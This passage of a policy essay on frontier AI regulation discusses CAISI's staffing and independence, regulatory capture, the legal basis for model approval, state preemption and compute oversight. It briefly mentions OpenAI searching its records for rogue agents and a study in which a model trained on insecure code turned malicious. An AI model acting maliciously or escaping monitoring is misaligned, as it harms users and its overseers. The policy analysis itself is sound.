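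This also leaves room for favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that the order could let officials punish companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was one such company. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

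None of this proves that the action against Fable was retaliation. OpenAI had no such quarrel, and officials held back its model too. They may also have had a technical reason for treating the two models differently, since Fable was already public when Amazon found the problem. But a company punished for its politics could receive the same uninformative letter as a company with a dangerous model.

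Without a public record of these reviews, a hospital choosing between two models can't look up whether the government tested either of them, what it found, or whether the developer fixed any problems. Other researchers can't check whether the tests were any good.

The government could publish a short notice after each release and still keep most of the benefits of secrecy. The notice could name the model, the review dates, the types of risk the testers examined and any conditions the developer accepted, while the test questions and attacks stayed classified. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when officials block a model, and possibly to give itself the power to overturn the decision.

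## The regulator's staff, money and independence

When the Trump administration forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, the government's testers at CAISI had little influence on the decision, though they seem to have tested one of the models days earlier. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a struggle among senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. A regulator with a veto would need more testers than CAISI has, and their findings would need to influence decisions.

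### How big the agencies are

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. IFP, a Washington think tank, also counts half of a two-year loan and puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million. Comparisons of the two differ largely because of the loan. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times.

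| | Staff | Yearly budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FDA's drug programme** | Over 5,000 before the layoffs of 2025 | Over $2 billion | Drug companies pay about two-thirds |
| **Nuclear Regulatory Commission** | About 2,800 in 2025 | About $950 million | Mostly reactor owners and applicants |
| **Bank examiners** | Over 60,000 in 2022, by one count | Spread over many agencies | Mostly the banks |
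| **UK AI Security Institute** | Over 100 technical staff | About $88 million | Taxpayers |
| **CAISI** | Under a third of the British total | About $15 million | Taxpayers |

Carpenter and Ezell's count of bank examiners is probably much too high. They attribute all of the examiners to government agencies, but the labour statistics they used have a category of financial examiners that also includes people who check compliance inside private firms. The two main federal bank supervisors, the FDIC and the Comptroller of the Currency, together had fewer than 10,000 employees of all kinds in 2023.

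An AI regulator could be far smaller than the FDA because it would oversee only a few developers. In the earlier example, developers submitted 48 model versions a year. If ten specialists spent six weeks on each version, the regulator would need 60 specialists. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so the reviews would cost about $21 million a year. That excludes computing power, inspections and developing better tests.

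### Pay and computing power

IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. By that estimate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 28 people and nothing else. Special hiring rules let the government pay senior scientists somewhat more, but frontier developers have offered leading researchers millions of dollars a year.

Some experts work for the government despite the lower salary. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. One attraction is that government testers can see several companies' models before release, which no company can offer. The work will become less attractive if officials ignore what the testers find.

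Computing power is also expensive. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. By IFP's formula, about $5.7 million of this would go on computing. OpenAI spends more than that every 12 days searching its old records for rogue agents. Testers can save money by running a model on the developer's servers, but the developer may then see their test questions and train the next model on them. The British institute has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion.

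Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration asked for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise only $20 million, because House rules cap the amount. An earlier draft by its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, would have authorised $100 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, since an authorisation only permits spending.

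### Letting the industry pay

The FDA used to be short of reviewers too. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid for much of the reviewing, and in return the agency has promised to finish most reviews by a deadline. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data, which the FDA keeps even if it turns the drug down.

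The agency hired more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard applications fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

It is harder to tell whether the fees made the FDA more lenient. The same auditors found that companies withdrew 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 for safety reasons, and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be due to chance. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter found a similar pattern in a 2012 study with other co-authors. The deadlines may therefore have done some harm, though they could do the same harm if taxpayers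 paid for the reviews.

In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

The companies' leverage comes from the renewal of the fee law every five years, when the FDA negotiates fees and deadlines with the industry before Congress votes. The AI Now Institute also objects that the agency has to present its budget to the companies it reviews. The problem would be worse in AI, where a handful of developers would pay nearly all the fees. Congress could avoid the negotiation by setting a levy in law that every large developer pays, whether or not it submits a model that year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants by the hour, which also keeps the fee independent of the decision but makes a thorough review more expensive for the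 company.

IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The foundation would bring in money sooner than a mandatory levy on companies, but donors could stop giving after an unwelcome test result.

### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Money can lead to capture even when nobody takes a bribe, and so can an agency's dependence on companies for information, because they know their products best. Bank regulators reduce this dependence by collecting hundreds or even thousands of figures from each bank every quarter. Carpenter and Ezell point out that frontier AI developers' documentation is patchy by comparison.

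Staff members' job prospects can also weaken a regulator's independence. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A CAISI tester who hopes to work at OpenAI might likewise hesitate to fail its model.

A company can also lobby the agency's superiors. CAISI is badly placed to resist this, since the White House has been taking control of it. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. (By then the administration had renamed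 the body CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about the decision. NIST still displays an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. If CAISI could publish only the faults of foreign models, its reports would be a poor guide to which model is safer.

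Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI prominence and money. That may bring both, but a testing body that reports to the president's staff will find it hard to publish results that embarrass them.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of a little over 40 people oversaw about 1,500 employees who did this work. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that bringing all such work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

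Boeing gave the 737 MAX bigger engines than earlier 737s had, and these tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speed, where a reading from a single sensor could trigger it.

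Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but the officials responsible for pilot training did not. In March 2016 those officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In an internal survey that year, which House investigators later obtained, 39% of the Boeing checkers who responded reported undue pressure.

A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the crash killed 189 people. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157.

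In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA must also approve the individual manufacturers' employees who check designs on its behalf. These reforms did not fix the FAA's oversight of factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, and federal investigators called the FAA's oversight ineffective.

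An AI regulator could repeat the FAA's mistake if its staff don't share what they know. A developer might tell the government's hacking experts that its model can now run code for hours, while the officials who set the conditions for release still think of it as a chatbot.

### Auditors the developer pays

The outside auditors promised in the White House accord will be more independent than Boeing's checkers, who worked for Boeing, but each AI developer will still choose and pay its own auditors. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing's checkers, whereas no federal agency licenses AI auditors.

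Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it, so a quarrel over the accounts could have cost it $52 million a year. Enron collapsed in 2001, after hiding large debts. The next year Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and made the partners in charge rotate after five years. It also created a board, now funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers, to inspect audits. In 2024 that board still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed, though it picks many audits because they are risky.

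Similar rules could stop an AI evaluator from selling consulting to a developer it tests, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for access to its models. A developer can punish a critical evaluator by giving it the next model a week later than rival evaluators. The law would therefore have to guarantee access as well as control payment. Randomly assigning auditors to developers, as in the Gujarat experiment, would help with both problems once there are enough competent auditors.

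### Keeping the regulator honest

Publishing the reasons for its decisions helps protect a regulator against every route to capture. If it has to explain why it approved a model, outside researchers can compare the explanation with what the model does later, and a court can check it against the law. But the regulator can write reasons that reveal little, and it will have to keep some evidence about weapons secret.

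Cooling-off periods reduce officials' temptation to favor a future employer. A senior examiner who led the examination of a large bank can't take a job there for a year after leaving the government. A longer ban would reduce the temptation further but make hiring harder, since many of the best candidates come from the developers and expect to return. The British institute's chief technology officer, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Banning officials from working for developers they have personally reviewed would hurt recruitment less than banning them from the whole industry.

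Rules meant to keep a regulator independent protect it better from companies than from politicians. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is run by five commissioners with fixed terms, which are meant to keep a president from controlling it, but President Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

### Whether approval protects the biggest developers

Even an honest regulator might help large companies at the expense of small ones. Neel Guha and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023) that licensing could concentrate the industry and be hard to reconcile with open-weight models. Adam Thierer makes a similar argument and is suspicious when large developers call for licensing, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2023.

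Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they take 0.02% of revenue at a developer that brings in $50 billion and 20% at one that brings in $50 million. A university that publishes a model's weights may earn nothing from the model.

Exempting small firms removes most of this burden. For a firm at California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same $10 million is 2% of revenue. But a small company can build a dangerous model cheaply, so a wide exemption gives up some safety to protect competition. Large developers' support for rules doesn't show whether they want to keep out competitors or are worried about the same accidents as everyone else. The details of what they propose are better evidence, and Anthropic's framework would exempt most small firms.

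The AI Now Institute, which favours stronger rules, calls the FDA a clear example of regulatory hurdles reducing competition. Drug innovation became more concentrated after 1962, but small biotechnology companies now originate more than half of new drugs, often selling them to larger companies before the most expensive trials. Patents make this possible, because investors will pay for trials if nobody else can sell the drug. AI start-ups have no comparable protection, so the drug industry's experience is only partly reassuring about competition in AI.

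A regulator can favour large firms without having been captured by them. In a 2004 model, Carpenter showed that a regulator acting in good faith may approve familiar firms' products faster because it knows more about those firms. Regulators also have a practical reason to tolerate concentration, since a few large developers are easier to watch than hundreds of small ones.

In 1984 Congress made it much cheaper to enter the drug market by letting generic manufacturers rely on the original company's trials, and generics now fill about 90% of American prescriptions. An AI law could similarly let a small firm that adapts an approved model reuse the developer's evidence and test only its own changes. This wouldn't help a newcomer training a frontier model from scratch, but that training usually costs over $100 million, so spending $10 million on compliance would add less than a tenth.

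## Legal authority, state law and national borders

Even a regulator with enough staff and money has only the powers that Congress gives it. No American law requires approval for frontier models, and the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to claim the power to require it under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

### Why an existing agency can't simply claim frontier models

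In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that Congress had not meant to give the agency this power. Congress passed a law granting it in 2009. The FDA would have a weaker case for regulating frontier models than it had for cigarettes, because its authority over software depends on a medical purpose.

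The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could punish a developer for advertising safety tests it had never run. It has also made companies delete models trained on improperly collected data. But it acts after a company has done something wrong, and its statute doesn't let it require companies to get permission before selling a product. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of AI regulation, points out that NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, can write standards but can't enforce them.

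The major questions doctrine limits how broadly an agency can read an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had used a clause about the "best system of emission reduction" to push power companies from coal towards gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held that a decision of such economic and political importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to approval of AI models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

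For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

Congress can avoid both problems by writing the power explicitly into a statute. The FRONTIER Act, for example, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

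The agency would then have to write detailed rules. According to Mark and Scher, a White House office can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Congress can exempt an agency from most of them.

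### What a president can do alone

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock and others, 2024), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. According to the memo, the most promising partial substitutes are the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the FTC's consumer protection powers.

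An executive order tells agencies how to use powers they already have, but it can't create a new power over private companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

The government can also refuse to buy models that haven't passed its tests, but a developer can turn down the sale. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with several AI developers were worth up to $200 million each, or 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Courts may also strike down conditions that have little to do with the purchase. When President Biden required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid, judges blocked the rule in much of the country.

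The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more direct power over companies. Of its main titles, Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders, Title III pays for more production of critical goods, and Title VII includes a power to collect information (Ball and Frazier, *Kicking the Tires*, 2026). President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on this law, and nobody challenged the order in court. But Ball and Frazier think making a company hand over a model for vetting doesn't fit any of the three titles.

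The Defense Production Act is even less suited to blocking a release, because it exists to increase supply. In February 2026 the Pentagon considered using it to make Anthropic provide its models without the company's restrictions. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer, said no president had ever used the law to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe (Military Times, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

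Export control law comes closest to an existing veto, and in June it forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* gives the two legal grounds in Commerce's letter. The first lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground seems a poor fit for a directive that covered every foreigner, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

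Both grounds depend on the idea that a company exports a model when a foreigner uses it online. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that export rules have long covered software, so they clearly cover sending a file of weights abroad. But a user who types a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on an American server. Commerce claims that such access is an export, a position Mondaq calls novel. A court may never settle the question, since Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days and export law rules out most ordinary lawsuits.

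Even if the claim is right, export law can't require approval for sales to Americans. A developer that checked its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans.

### Is a model speech?

Even a clear statute has to satisfy the First Amendment. Critics compare requiring approval for a model to requiring approval for a book before it can be printed. Their argument depends on three premises, none of which the courts have fully settled for AI.

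**Courts have treated some code as speech.** In the 1990s the US government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

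Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the training algorithms that people write as protected speech, but probably not a model's weights, because people don't learn ideas by reading a trillion weights. If they are right, a rule on releasing weights is easier to defend than a rule on publishing research.

Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that people produce with a model as speech, just as they protect what people write with other tools. Readers have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The closest decision on chatbots tentatively goes the other way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

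**Approval before release is a prior restraint.** A prior restraint stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards, and courts almost never allow it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

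Courts treat licensing schemes somewhat more leniently. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that such a scheme must provide a quick decision and prompt court review, and that the censor must bear the burden of proof. In 2000 an appeals court upheld a registration requirement for the sellers of a program that signaled when to trade currency futures, because users were supposed to follow its instructions without thinking.

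The legal standard would depend on what the regulator tests. If it tests whether a model explains how to make a virus, it is regulating content, and the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Testing whether an agent breaks into other companies' servers is instead about conduct. The government can sometimes meet the standard for content rules, as it did in 2010, when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in international law.

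Training a model to pass a safety test might also change what it says about other subjects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became malicious in unrelated conversations. Mark and Scher expect a better understanding of training to reduce this problem.

A statute with published standards, deadlines and court review would probably survive, but it might have to differ from drug law. The FDA can turn down a drug because the company's evidence is too weak, whereas under *Freedman* the government has to justify a refusal. If courts treated the release of a model as protected speech, an AI regulator might have to prove danger instead of waiting for the developer to prove safety.

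The informal process that delayed GPT-5.6 Sol would be harder to defend than most of the bills if the government ever made it compulsory. The White House itself warned in June that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

### The fight over state law

States can regulate AI until federal law stops them, and their rules can affect companies elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states produced nearly all the pork sold there.

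Technology companies complain of a patchwork of state AI laws and want Congress to preempt them (displace them with federal law). Congress has resisted so far. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), the Senate rejected a broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1. Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes another attempt, in November 2025, to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

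In December 2025 President Trump tried to pressure states directly by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from those with AI laws the department considered onerous. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and states can argue that Congress never attached this condition to the money. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the effort had stalled in the courts.

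In March the White House asked Congress for a law limiting state regulation of AI. Under its blueprint, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

The draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June took the same approach. For three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives examples from Trahan's office. California could no longer require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still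 enforcing the federal version.

Development and use are hard to separate. If a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with children, the rule would cover use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply. The draft also exempted laws of general applicability, and the Institute for Law & AI found no court decisions that clarify what this phrase would mean for AI.

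Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, objected that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, New York's deadline would survive only if the federal rule were a floor. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, and the MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act drafts would also keep stronger ones.

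A federal minimum that states can exceed works well for reporting, since a developer can easily send a second report, but less well for approval. A developer usually offers the same model nationwide, so if one state could refuse a model that the federal regulator had approved, the strictest state might decide for the whole country. Congress could reserve approval for the federal regulator and still let states demand faster reports and impose higher fines.

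### Can someone sue over an approved product?

Preemption can also stop injured people from suing under state law. Drug and device law give different answers.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its strictest review of devices, and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for devices. The Supreme Court threw out the claims by eight votes to one. It had earlier let patients sue over devices that reached the market through the much less strict 510(k) review.

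The plaintiff in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) was a musician who lost part of an arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the law on prescription drugs has no clause like the one for devices. The Court let her keep her award, partly because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. Two years later it ruled against patients who had taken a generic drug, because generic manufacturers must copy the original label and so couldn't have changed the warning.

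A frontier developer can usually strengthen its filters whenever it likes, so its position is closer to Wyeth's than to the generic manufacturer's. If an AI law did not address lawsuits, approval would probably not protect the developer from them. Congress could follow medical device law and offer protection only to models that pass a full review. This would give developers a reason to seek the stricter review, but people harmed by a fault that the regulator missed might get no compensation.

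### Downloads and borders

Customs officers can stop a shipment of unapproved pills at a port, although many small parcels get through. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Someone with a fast connection of one gigabit per second can download it from abroad in a little over two hours without the file passing through customs.

A country can still control most commercial use. It can ban cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model and hospitals from buying it. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that compulsory American reviews could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the US market. Such reviews could not stop a determined individual from running one at home.

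A regulator therefore has a better chance if it acts before the weights exist. A large training run needs thousands of chips, in one place or in closely connected sites, which use a lot of electricity. The table assumes a 90-day run at the chip speed used earlier, and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

| Training run | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's threshold** | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
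| **EU threshold for stricter rules** | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| **DeepSeek V3, final run** | 3 × 10²⁴ | 960 | 1.4 megawatts |

The first run would use as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes. The power company would know about it, and satellite images would show the building and its cooling equipment. But electricity use shows how much computing is going on, not what it is for, because a data centre that answers customers' questions can use as much power as one that trains a model.

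The data centre's operator knows who rents the chips, for how long, and how much data the chips exchange. The amount of data exchanged is a clue to whether the chips are working on one big task. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, proposed tracking data centres that could efficiently produce frontier models and requiring them to check customers who use large amounts of computing. A developer could try to avoid notice by splitting a training run among ten operators, so a regulator would have to combine their reports to see the whole run.

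Regulating AI through the computing used to train it becomes less effective as training requires less computing. In 2024 researchers led by Anson Ho estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 500. A regulator could still find the most capable models, because their developers would keep using enormous amounts of computing, but it would have much more trouble finding everyone who could build a model with a particular dangerous ability.

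### How drug regulators share the work

Drug regulators in different countries cooperate on technical guidelines but make their own decisions about each drug. In 1990, regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan set up a body to agree on these guidelines, now called the International Council for Harmonisation. China's regulator joined in 2017. A drug company can use largely the same application file in all these places.

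Regulators also rely on each other's inspections. The FDA can accept a French inspector's report on a French factory instead of sending its own staff. Since 2019 it has run Project Orbis, in which regulators from several countries review the same cancer drug at the same time.

AI regulators could begin by agreeing on a format for test results and a definition of an incident. Ten governments, including the American and British ones, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and it has run joint tests of models. Accepting each other's security inspections would be harder, because a developer's defences against theft are sensitive. National security also hinders cooperation. The Fable directive made no exception for British testers, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is unclear whether the White House's unpublished framework allows companies to share models with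 other governments.

For open-weight models, governments would have to agree on a minimum standard for release as well as on how to test. Drug regulators can mostly do without a shared release standard, because most of the harm from a bad drug stays in the country that approved it. But if one country lets a developer publish dangerous weights, people everywhere can download them.

### Would approval hand the lead to China?

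President Trump gave this worry as his reason for not signing an earlier version of the June order. According to CBN, he said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and added that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so the difference between the two figures suggests that such estimates depend on the method used. Both estimates predate the current models.

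A 30-day review would use up about a third of a three-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month one. A review of 6 to 10 months, like the FDA's, could use up either. But these figures apply to a lead in products on sale. A developer can keep training its next model while a regulator examines the current one, so a short review before release would reduce its research lead only a little. Requiring approval before training or internal use would reduce it more.

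Parts of an approval regime could protect the lead over Chinese developers. Requirements to secure model weights would make it harder for a Chinese company to steal a model, and checks on customers could make it harder to distil one. Chinese developers also have to wait for their own regulator's approval before they launch a public chatbot, although the regulator mostly examines what the chatbot says.

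A small gap between American and Chinese models also weakens the case for approval. If an open-weight Chinese model will have the same dangerous ability three months later, blocking an American model delays the danger by only three months. A large gap reduces the drawbacks of approval and makes it more useful. Anyone who argues that China is close behind therefore has a stronger case for an agreement with China than for releasing models without review.

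How much three months helps depends on the danger. Software companies can fix many security flaws in that time if they get early access to a model that finds them. But even the first Covid vaccines, developed at record speed, took about 11 months to reach the public.
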